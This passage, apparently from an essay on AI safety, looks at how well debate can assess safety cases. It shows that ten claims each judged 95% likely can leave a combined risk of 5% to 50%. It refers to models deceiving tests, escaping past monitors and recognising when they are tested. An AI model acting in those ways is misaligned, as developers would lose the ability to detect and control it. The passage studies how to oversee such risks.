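Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, such as that a certain test would have detected deception or that a monitor would notice an escape attempt. A separate debate about each claim ends with a 95% probability that it is true. If the claims are independent, there is a 60% chance that all ten are true. That chance could be as high as 95% if the claims tend to be false together, or as low as 50% if they tend to be false separately. The risk that at least one claim is false could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and judging all ten debates perfectly would not narrow this range.

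The debaters could also argue about how the claims are related. One might argue that if the test missed the deception, the monitor would probably miss it too, because both depend on the model's written reasoning. This would help, and an opponent has an incentive to point out connections that the other side has ignored. To find the chance that all ten claims are true, the judge would need only ten numbers: the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones are true. But if the safety case still holds when some claims are false and fails when others are, the judge may need to consider many of the 1,024 possible combinations of true and false claims. The judge also gets no feedback on these probabilities, and skill at estimating single quantities may not carry over to estimating them.

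Prover-estimator debate uses probabilities, but it doesn't remove this difficulty, because its guarantee holds only if small errors in those probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. In this example, a developer who would release a system at a 5% risk but not at 50% could reach either decision from the same ten probabilities.

Debate is probably better at finding flaws in a safety case than at estimating how much risk remains. If a safety case assumes that the model can't recognise a test, an opponent can show the judge evidence that it can, and the judge only has to follow that one argument. To decide whether the remaining risk is 2% or 20%, the judge has to weigh all the surviving arguments together, and in experiments so far, weak judges have had trouble weighing even two.
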